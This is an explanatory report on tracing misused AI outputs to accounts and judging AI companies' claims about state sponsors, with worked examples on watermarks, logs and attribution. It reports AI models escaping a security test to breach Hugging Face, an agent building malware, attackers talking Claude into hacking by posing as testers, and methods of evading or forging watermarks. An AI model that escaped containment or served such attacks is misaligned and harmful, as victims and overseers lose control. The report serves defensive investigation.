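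Linking accounts also threatens the privacy of people who use an intermediary for good reasons. Some services forward requests without their customers' names so that people can ask about an illness or a legal problem in private. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise these customers by comparing their requests with conversations it had already linked to a name.

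The researchers correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of known users among programmers using coding tools, but there were only about 30 of these users, and programmers tend to return to the same projects. For users of a general chatbot, the share was at most about 10 per cent. Both tests allowed false matches for 10 per cent of people the provider had never seen before. With 1,000 known users and 1,000 newcomers on a general chatbot, the method would correctly recognise at most about 100 people and mistake about 100 newcomers for somebody else. That is far too unreliable to support an accusation, but the people correctly recognised would still suffer a serious loss of privacy.

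Small clues can also identify a person when combined. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent web access and 30 private conversations with identifying details masked. The agent correctly named one person, but for most of the other conversations it could only narrow the search to a broad group. The researchers could check the name because the conversations came from a group of no more than 12 people, so the test provides little evidence of how often this would work with strangers.

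### A hacktivist on stolen keys

A case in Anthropic's September report shows how badly account records can mislead. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacker worked for a month using only stolen API keys, so the accounts belonged to victims.

Anthropic nevertheless describes the operation in detail. The hacker targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. From one platform for managing political campaigns, they took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. They then built a search engine that let strangers look up by name anyone connected with a political movement. Anthropic does not name anyone as banned or explain how it separated the hacker's requests from those of the accounts' legitimate owners. The subject matter would probably have been enough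 to tell them apart in many cases, since few companies would ask an AI model for help attacking political parties.

Anthropic calls the hacker a hacktivist and says one person built the whole search engine, both of which are conclusions on the operational layer. The company mentions no sponsor, but does not say whether it looked for one. A state front might choose the same targets and publish the same data, as several Russian and Iranian groups have done.

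### How a lawsuit exposed a chain

Microsoft reached people behind a relay by going to court. In late July 2024 it noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images, and found that the keys had been stolen. In December it sued ten unknown people in a court in Virginia, which let it seize a website the group depended on.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members of the group speculating online about who the defendants were after the court papers became public in January 2025. Someone posted a link to the LinkedIn profile of a member known as "Fiz". Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and one message described a relay with more than 3,500 users. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft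 names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to law enforcement agencies.

Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into people who made the tools, people who adapted them and sold access, and users. Microsoft alleges that four of the users made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Three others used the stolen access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

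The relay's own records could have helped show what each customer used it for. Microsoft alleges that the relay's software logged customers' requests and saved copies of the images on a rented server. A provider usually can't obtain such records without help from a court or a hosting company. The lawsuit widened the range of sources the investigation could draw on, which Rid and Buchanan call its aperture.

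Members who accuse each other may be trying to protect themselves, so Microsoft would have needed to check what they said. Its complaint also contains allegations, not a court's findings. The method worked partly because these people knew each other and talked in places that Microsoft was monitoring. It would reveal less about customers who pay a relay and never speak to anyone.

### Students with an unknown sponsor

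Even when a provider identifies the operators, it may not know whom they work for. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations around the world. Anthropic found that two of them were undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

The group used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products, break into companies and collect foreign military documents. It obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Target lists and stolen passwords carried over from one session to the next, so Anthropic could see how the operators organised their work. Anthropic banned the accounts.

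Anthropic calls this an espionage operation and says the documents matched a state's intelligence priorities. But it says the operators' hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which is odd for a group spying on foreign governments. The students may have worked for a state or a contractor, or they may have been gaining experience to help them find jobs. Anthropic names no sponsor, and the published evidence isn't strong enough to choose between these explanations.

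### Is sophistication still a clue?

Anthropic argues that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", whereas investigators used to treat a difficult attack as a sign of a capable organisation. It made a similar argument in 2025, after the extortion case. Its September report describes a hacktivist, a criminal group and a Russian-speaking espionage group that all used AI agents to attack many victims, which would previously have required teams.

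An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are ten criminal groups for every state group. Half the state groups can carry out a certain complex attack, but only 1 per cent of the criminals can. If each capable group is equally likely to be responsible, the probability that a state group did it is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

If AI raises the criminals' share to 20 per cent, the probability falls to:

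0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.2

The same attack would now point towards criminals.

Other traditional clues may lose value. The espionage group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, which could leave investigators with less shared code to compare. Some of GTG-10007's software kept working while its owners were away, so investigators would learn little about the owners' working hours from its activity. One person built GTG-50029's search engine, so investigators can no longer infer a large team from the amount of work.

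Anthropic's claim is too broad if it covers every kind of attack. Anthropic can observe only the attackers it caught using Claude, and it acknowledges that none of them depended on an entirely new technique. An AI model can write code, but it can't supply the inside information that an attack like Stuxnet depends on. Attacks that require rare equipment, secret information or people in the right place should still narrow the list of suspects.

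Anthropic thinks intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than skill does. The espionage group's repeated interest in Ukrainian officials and drone makers is a better clue to whether a state is behind it than the quality of its tools. But a front tries to disguise its intent, and criminals may steal the same files to sell to a government.

The operator's skill may remain a useful clue for the provider, because the provider can see which parts of the attack the operator understood and which the model had to explain. Victims see only the finished attack. The North Korean workers, for example, seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude, although their employers thought they had hired competent engineers.

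## Can a harmful output be traced back to the account that produced it?

Investigators sometimes start without an account. The police may have a threatening letter, a security company may have a piece of malware, and a victim may have a log of what an intruder did on its network. To trace this material to an account, they need to find out whether AI produced it, which model it was, and who sent the request.

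The victim of an attack may recognise that an AI agent carried it out, while the developer publicly identifies the model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use or download, disclosed a break-in. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports the company's finding that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Cardiet's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own models, which had broken out of a security test. No customer was behind the attack, so there was no outside account to find.

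### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text while the model writes it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a simple design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Readers don't notice because several words would usually fit. Anyone with the key can recreate the halves and count the favoured tokens to detect the watermark.

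Suppose an investigator has a text of 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 should come from the favoured lists, but the investigator finds 130. The usual test, which *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes, measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.24

If such counts follow a bell curve, an unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times.

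That figure is a little optimistic. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000, and even that assumes each token is independent of the others. In real text, a repeated phrase can add the same favoured tokens several times. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the usual test raised more false alarms than theory predicts. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) also found that the scores of unmarked text did not follow the expected curve. A provider would need to test its detector on a large amount of ordinary writing before relying on such odds.

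When few texts carry a watermark, even an accurate detector can flag more texts wrongly than correctly. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, imagine a million documents, of which 1,000 are watermarked. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 false ones. They argue that a legal accusation needs a different standard of evidence from a label on a web page.

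### From marking a model to marking an account

Most current watermarks show only whether AI wrote a text, according to *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026). To identify accounts, a provider could give each one its own key and test a suspicious text against every key. But each added key increases the chance that the text will match an innocent account. The table uses the bell-curve estimate for a text of 200 tokens.

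| Favoured tokens | z | Chance of scoring this high, per key | Expected false matches, a million accounts | Expected false matches, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.83 | 1 in 430 | About 2,300 | 0.2 |
| 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 | About 11 | 0.001 |
| 140 | 5.66 | 1 in 130 million | 0.008 | Less than 0.000001 |

A score of 130 is strong evidence when only one key is tested, but in a search of a million accounts, about 11 innocent ones would score that high. A score of 140 would probably identify the right account. Investigators can also rely on weaker marks if they have other evidence. For example, a score of 130 is enough if the time of a request has already narrowed the search to 100 accounts.

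Short texts are much harder to trace. In a text of 50 tokens, 45 (90 per cent) would have to come from the favoured lists to keep the expected number of false matches below 0.01, compared with 70 per cent for the longer text. A model that had to choose listed tokens that often might start to write strangely. *Look It Up* (2026) points out that researchers mostly use texts of about 200 tokens to test marks that identify a source, although product reviews and social media posts are often shorter.

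Another method encodes an account number in the text as a string of bits. Twenty bits are enough for a million accounts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). In a crude version, each bit would get ten of the 200 tokens. If each token has a 70 per cent chance of carrying the right value, a majority vote recovers any one bit correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. Designers can add spare bits for correcting errors, but those also use up tokens.

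Editing makes this less reliable. If edits lowered a text's score from 140 to 120, a search of a million accounts would produce thousands of false matches. Phan and colleagues also list forgery among the known attacks. Someone who learned to imitate an account's mark could frame its owner, much as the makers of Olympic Destroyer tried to implicate North Korea. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) advises against using a watermark as the only evidence in a major decision.

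People may also combine text from several accounts, to hide or because they are writing together. If the account numbers embedded in the text are badly designed, the combined text could then point to a stranger's account. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) draws on collusion-secure fingerprinting codes, which are meant to ensure that combined text still points to at least one contributor. These codes work only up to a chosen group size. The length of a standard code grows with the square of that size, so protecting against ten people takes about 25 times as much text as protecting against two.

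*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) applies similar codes to copies of a model instead of to the text it produces. A developer could give each company that licenses the model a slightly different copy. In tests, the method identified the right licensee at least 98.8 per cent of the time without access to the model's internal workings. That could help a developer find out whose copy had leaked, but not who was using the leaked copy.

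### What providers mark today

*ByteMark* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude already watermark text. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic based its system on SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published, and applies it when Claude makes "low-stakes" choices between words.

Anthropic made the change mainly because of European law. United Nations University explains that Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that others can detect them. Anthropic says that Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that providers had until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. A provider can comply by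 marking content as AI-generated without recording who requested it, and no provider appears to mark text by account.

The lack of a watermark is weak evidence that a model didn't produce an output. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI has focused its watermarking on images and audio, and that Claude's watermark may be undetectable in text that is short or heavily rewritten. Claude may also leave a watermark on a person's letter that it only proofread, so a watermark can mislead about who wrote the text.

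Investigators also need someone to run the test. Anthropic lets selected businesses check their own Claude outputs and plans to widen access, but anyone else needs its cooperation to run the test. *ByteMark* proposes a single detection rule for every participating company's models. This would make it easier to tell that AI wrote a text, but not necessarily which company's model wrote it.

Watermarks are useful when a request passes through an intermediary because they stay in the text. CyberInsider reports that they also apply when customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Text from a relay should carry them too, unless the relay changes it. A mark could therefore expose a company that passes off Claude's answers as those of its own model. But even a mark unique to each account would identify only the relay's account, which all its customers share.

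Such a mark would also outlast the provider's copy of the conversation, which would help an investigator who finds a text years later. But it would let the provider identify someone who had used AI to polish an anonymous complaint about an employer. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this privacy risk and recommends anonymising or encrypting the hidden message.

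### Keys and prompts inside malware

Some malware queries an AI model while it runs. It needs an API key and a prompt to do this, and attackers often build both into the program, where investigators can find them.

The malware LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, prompted a Chinese model called Qwen2.5-Coder for Windows commands that would collect documents and information about the infected computer. It reached the model through Hugging Face, using about 270 keys according to the security company Cato Networks (2025). In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, attributes its use to the GRU's APT28 and thinks the keys were probably stolen. If so, tracing them would lead to the people they were stolen from. The prompts are more useful because they show what the attackers wanted, but many spies and criminals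 want documents, so the prompts alone would not identify the attackers.

The PROMPTFLUX malware, which Google discovered in June 2025, contained a single Gemini API key and prompted the model to rewrite its code to evade antivirus software. Because Google runs Gemini, it was unusually well placed to look up the account behind the key. The file names suggested financially motivated criminals. Google disabled the "assets associated with this activity" but did not attribute the malware to a particular group, though it may know more than it published.

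A key in a file is weak evidence of wrongdoing. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which found over 6,000 different keys in more than 7,000 files. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these files were harmless programs whose developers had leaked their keys by accident. If a key does belong to malware, the provider can revoke it and may stop the malware from working, but then it can no longer see who else uses the key. Intelligence agencies face a similar choice when they decide whether to expose an operation.

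Prompts and keys can also link one piece of malware to another. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a tool from the security group Cisco Talos that groups malware samples by these traces. As with other shared code, attackers can copy a prompt, which weakens the evidence. The evidence also comes from a small number of known cases. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that Fetterman counted about nine named families of AI-enabled malware, some of them research demonstrations, before the tool found about 20 more samples.

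CLOSEDQUORUM, one of the new finds, queries models from up to four companies for instructions on what to do next. Talos connected it to activity on a forum for credit card fraud but could not identify its creator.

Better evidence may be on the attacker's own computer. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) describes logs of prompts that Talos collected from attackers' machines, where coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had saved them. Such a log connects a request to a particular machine without help from the provider, but investigators still have to show who was using the machine.

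### Logs and legal requests

If investigators find a prompt in malware, the provider can search its records for the same words. The victim's network logs may also show when the request was sent. If the provider receives 10,000 requests a second, knowing the time to the second leaves 10,000 candidates, but perhaps only one of them contains the prompt. Tracing a published article to an account is harder, because the author may have edited it or combined answers from several models.

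A harmful output can be traced to an account only if the provider still has the records. Retention periods vary between companies, products and contracts. With a 30-day limit like that of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, an investigator who discovers malware six weeks after an attack is too late to find the request that produced it. Discovery can take much longer, as in Moonlight Maze, where the FBI found intrusions that had started two years earlier.

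American authorities can slow this loss. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can require a communications or computing service to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant or court order. The law dates from 1986, so courts may have to settle how parts of it apply to AI services. A preservation request can't recover records the provider has already deleted. Investigators in another country usually need help from the provider's government, which takes time. A company can also sue, as Microsoft did in the Storm-2139 case, and obtain evidence from others through the court.

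A copy of a request may exist even if the provider promised to keep no records. OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many companies that host models, and some of these companies qualify for "zero data retention". The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three hosting companies and that OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from the zero data retention scheme. In a case like this, a thief may have a record of a request that the police cannot get from the provider.

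### Where the trail ends

In one of the best-documented recent cases, the trail ended at a relay. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that uploaded a fake model to Hugging Face on 24 November. Loading the model unsafely would have run a program that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key, database password and task list online.

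A mistake of the kind Rid and Buchanan describe showed researchers at the security company JFrog that an agent was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller, but the researchers could not identify the person directing it. OpenAI's records may name only the reseller.

Google Cloud describes Xanthorox, a service for criminals that claims to run its own model but depends on commercial ones. The providers of those models may therefore have logs of requests that the criminals believed were private.

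The trail can also end with the victim of the attack. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes malware that Talos found in use in October 2026. The malware sends an attacker's questions to OpenAI from the infected computer and can charge them to the victim's API key. When it does, both the key and the IP address belong to the victim, whereas requests on a stolen key usually come from an unfamiliar machine.

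*NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Talos's view that using victims' keys leaves no trace attributable to the attacker. That seems right for OpenAI's billing and access records, but too strong overall. The text of the requests may contain clues to who the attacker is, and the malware has to send the answers back to a server the attacker controls. Talos found one such server online.

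Other attackers look for models that organisations run on their own machines and have left open to the internet. Cisco counted more than 1,100 exposed servers of one common type in September 2025. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and one group sent it the full instructions for an AI agent that breaks into computers. Symantec learned what the agent was meant to do, but not who had written the instructions. If the group had found a real server, the only record of its requests would have been on that server, if the owner kept one.

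Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to run, so an attacker who downloads one does not need to hijack anything and leaves no account to trace. A watermark is little help, because whoever runs the model also controls the software that would add it. Developers can try to build a watermark into the model itself, but Phan and colleagues note that later training can weaken it.

Open-weight models are now good enough for serious work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the leading commercial models refused to analyse the malware, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how it used the model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so an attacker who switches from a commercial model loses some capability but may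 still have enough. LAMEHUG's model was open-weight, so APT28 could have run it on its own server, and investigators would then have found no Hugging Face keys.

Investigators would still have had a server to trace. Large models need powerful hardware, and a company that rents it out may have a payment record or a login address. From there, investigators would have to rely on the methods they used before AI, such as looking for reused servers, careless registrations and people willing to talk.

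## How sound are AI companies' claims about state sponsors?

AI companies sometimes go beyond tracing accounts and publicly name the government they think is behind an operation. This is political attribution, which used to be the work of governments, security companies and a few journalists. AI companies are new to it, and most of their evidence is confidential.

### GTG-1002

The most disputed case so far is GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that in mid-September 2025 the company had caught hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people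 chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The company called the hackers a Chinese state-sponsored group and, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), made that assessment "with high confidence".

The report describes six phases of the attack in detail but gives no reason for thinking that the hackers worked for China. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave several reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not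 disclose.

Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, gave a similar list when he testified to Congress in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he mentioned the network that hid where the hackers' requests came from, the choice of targets, and a Chinese work schedule with lunch breaks and holidays.

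The infrastructure could be strong evidence, since hackers often reuse servers, but neither man identified the servers or the earlier groups. The working hours are much weaker evidence, because they are easy to fake and Anthropic had little time to observe them. The company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned the accounts over the next ten days, a period that included only three or four weekends. A contractor's employees also keep office hours, so the pattern can't show whether the hackers were intelligence officers or proxies.

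Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they had private models and Anthropic was likely to catch them. She told CyberScoop that they might have wanted to be caught to send Washington a message. Graham gave the simpler explanation that American models were better. This also fits the hackers' behaviour, since they would have had little reason to build a network that hid them if they wanted publicity. Anthropic has since described several other Chinese state-aligned users of Claude, which makes the choice look less strange, though Anthropic is the source for those cases too.

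### What outsiders could not check

Critics objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses. The Stack quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator "or attribution hint". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, found nothing in the report that defenders could use. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. The article also quotes a researcher who dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

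Publishing indicators would have answered only part of this criticism. With a list of addresses, an organisation could have searched its own logs and confirmed that someone had attacked it, but the list would not have shown who employed the attackers. To establish that, outsiders would have needed something like a match between those addresses and a known group's servers. The GTG-1002 report gave readers no trail of evidence like the one CrowdStrike published in the Putter Panda case.

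Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them privately is a reasonable way to protect potential victims without telling the hackers what gave them away. If some recipients had independently reached the same conclusion, that would also answer the doubts about the attribution to China, but Klein did not say that any had.

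A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report and criticised "accusations made without evidence". His response doesn't help to settle the matter, because China would probably have said much the same whether or not the accusation was true. In 2023 it rejected a Mandiant report as "far-fetched and unprofessional", according to Fortune (2023), and complained that the security industry rarely reports on American hacking.

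Governments also make accusations that outsiders can't check. Less than a month before Anthropic published its report, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national time centre with 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its post (Fortune, 2025).

### How a claim grows

People who repeated Anthropic's claim often made it stronger. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. At the hearing, Graham described the sponsor as the Chinese Communist Party instead of the Chinese state. Representative Seth Magaziner then said that the Chinese government itself had "just launched" the attack against the United States. Anthropic had attributed the attack to a state-sponsored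 group and said the targets were in several countries, which it did not name.

MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, was more cautious and attributed the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". The descriptions of techniques in its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cite Anthropic's report, so the entry does not appear to be an independent second opinion.

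Anthropic's wording has become weaker. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes the November 2025 case as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It doesn't explain the change, which may only be loose drafting, and gives no new evidence about who the hackers were.

### Counting the same clue twice

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are largely independent. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1 per cent of the hackers whom a provider catches work under a state's direction, so the odds are 1 to 99. One hacker keeps Chinese office hours, which investigators think is 20 times as likely under state direction as otherwise. The odds rise to 20 to 99, and the probability of state direction is:

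20 ÷ (20 + 99) ≈ 0.17

The hacker also stops work on a Chinese holiday. If that is 10 times as likely under state direction, and has nothing to do with the first clue, the probability becomes:

200 ÷ (200 + 99) ≈ 0.67

But people with office jobs usually get public holidays off, whoever employs them. Among hackers who already keep Chinese office hours, a holiday break may be only 1.5 times as likely under state direction:

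30 ÷ (30 + 99) ≈ 0.23

Investigators who overlook the connection would think a state was probably responsible, when the chance is less than one in four. Breaks for lunch and weekends would add even less evidence of state involvement, because they too mostly show that someone has an office job in China.

A different kind of clue would help much more. Suppose the hacker also used a server that investigators had already traced to a state group, and that this is 50 times as likely under state direction. The probability would then be:

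1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 99) ≈ 0.94

So the overlapping infrastructure that Klein mentioned could justify high confidence in the GTG-1002 case, even though the working hours could not. That holds only if the earlier attribution was right and other groups did not share the server.

The result also depends on the starting figure, and one per cent may be too low for hackers who attack government agencies. If it were 10 per cent, the two related clues alone would raise the probability to 0.77. Analysts may therefore agree about every clue but disagree about a case because they differ on how common state hackers are.

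### Confidence in the September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives reasons for many of its attributions, and sometimes a level of confidence. The table compares six of them.

| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence | Main published grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies whom public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard | None given | A Russian-speaking operator, methods and targets |
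| GTG-14010 | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low | Chinese-language work, targets, and bids for government contracts |
| GTG-14022 | A contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium | Official-style briefings that recommended action by ministries |
| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unknown clients | None given | About 70 websites run from one account |
| GTG-04001 | A local coordinator for a Russian influence organisation | None given | An outside tip, confirmed identities and links to Russian state media |
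| GTG-84002 | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High | A planning file that named officials as recipients |

GTG-14022 wrote daily briefings for Chinese officials about dissidents and foreign news coverage. Anthropic had high confidence that one actor ran two clusters of accounts, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than a state body. Rid and Buchanan would expect this greater uncertainty about the actor's relationship to the state.

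In GTG-14010, someone used Claude to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic has low confidence that the actor was a contractor working for state security rather than an agency acting directly. It gives no confidence level for its broader claim that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. The actor looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and Anthropic argues that nobody could use those relatives as leverage without help from China's domestic security services. That points to a government client, but a firm might look for the same people before it had won a contract. This is a realistic possibility because the actor was also drafting bids for government work.

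The wording about GTG-20006 is harder to interpret. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for APT29, which Britain and its partners have linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. "Consistent with" could mean that Anthropic reached the same conclusion from its own evidence, or only that it found nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also mentions a July 2026 Microsoft report on a technique the group used, taking over hotel wifi systems to infect guests' devices. The report supports Anthropic's description of the attack, but Anthropic doesn't cite it as evidence of who the attackers were.

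Anthropic was more restrained about GTG-54002, a network that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company but could not confirm who the clients were, and it found no evidence that any government was involved. It suspected some clients had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, partly because of a "heavy focus" on Congo. However, the 318 articles about Congo were less than 4 per cent of the total. The network's early followers are somewhat better evidence, since most were fake personas with a connection to Congo.

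Anthropic calls GTG-04001 a "Russian state-directed covert operation", which is one of the firmest claims in the report, though it has no confidence level. The operator, the man in the Central African Republic whom All Eyes on Wagner had brought to Anthropic's attention, produced material for a local radio station. Anthropic linked him to Politology, formerly the Wagner group's influence branch. It says the SVR is thought to have taken over Politology in late 2023, but not who made that assessment. If the SVR's control is looser than Anthropic assumes, the operator may have worked for Politology without acting on the state's orders. His coordination with the state media outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS makes Russian support likely, but it doesn't show who gave the orders.

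Even an attribution made with high confidence can be hard to evaluate from what Anthropic published. In GTG-84002, someone ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the United Nations. The planning file named senior Emirati officials as its intended readers, but consultants can address proposals to officials who never asked for them. Anthropic presumably had better evidence that the officials directed the work. If it didn't, it should have chosen a lower confidence level.

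Outsiders can partly check some claims. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa that matched text from Claude exactly. The post is public, but only Anthropic can see the conversation that produced the text. Anthropic also published addresses, domains or account names for many of the 2026 cases, which it had not done for GTG-1002.

### Google and OpenAI

Google has some advantages in attributing AI misuse to a state. Its security company, Mandiant, has followed groups such as APT28 for years, so Google can compare new evidence with a long record. Other researchers could examine PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that Google attributed to APT28. Anthropic's evidence about GTG-1002, by contrast, came mostly from inside its own service, and the label was new.

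OpenAI also names states. The Star reports that in February 2025 it said it had uncovered a Chinese security operation that built an AI tool to monitor anti-Chinese posts on Western social media. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about somebody who had returned to its platform after a ban. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but even with OpenAI's tip it could not identify the organisation behind it.

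### Who benefits from an accusation?

AI companies have commercial and political reasons to make accusations. In the same testimony in which he blamed China for GTG-1002, Graham asked Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He argued that Anthropic had been able to catch the hackers because they had to use an American model. Such restrictions would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, some of which it accuses of copying its models through distillation. Magaziner and another representative, Shri Thanedar, used the hearing to attack President Trump's decision to let the chip maker Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The GTG-1002 report also urged security teams to try AI for defence, which Anthropic sells.

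On the other hand, the report was embarrassing for Anthropic because it revealed that hackers had talked Claude into attacking real organisations by pretending to be security testers. Magaziner asked Graham why the company had taken about two weeks to notice. The September 2026 cases don't all suit American foreign policy either. They include a French company, officials of the United Arab Emirates and an Iranian opposition movement, and Anthropic says it found no evidence of state direction in several of them.

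An accusation against China can be true even if the company making it has a motive. The motive is more likely to affect which cases the company publicises and how firmly it words them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so it has few customers there to lose if it is wrong. A government has to consider trade and diplomacy before it accuses China, so it has a reason to demand more certainty.

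A company also doesn't need to know the sponsor to protect its service. Anthropic could have banned the GTG-1002 accounts, warned the victims and described the attack without mentioning China. Naming the country may have helped victims work out what the hackers wanted, but only if the attribution was right.

### Confirmation from elsewhere

Governments can add evidence that companies lack, such as intercepted messages. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA backed American AI companies' accusations about distillation. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and said the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness implies much less state involvement than direction, and on Healey's spectrum it might mean only that the government ignored what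 the Chinese companies did. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data, so their agreement could be less independent than it looks. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

People once had similar doubts about security companies, whose attributions many governments and journalists now use, and defenders of the AI companies can cite that precedent. But security companies earned trust partly because others could find their mistakes, as when criminal charges cast doubt on the theory that Anonymous Sudan was a Russian front. Anthropic may be the only organisation with enough evidence to notice if it names the wrong sponsor.

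A company would need years to establish a good record of attribution. Suppose later indictments or leaks settle ten of its high-confidence attributions, and all ten prove correct. A company that was right only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting all ten right (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Most cases are never settled, and those that are may have been easier to attribute.

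### Could an independent body do better?
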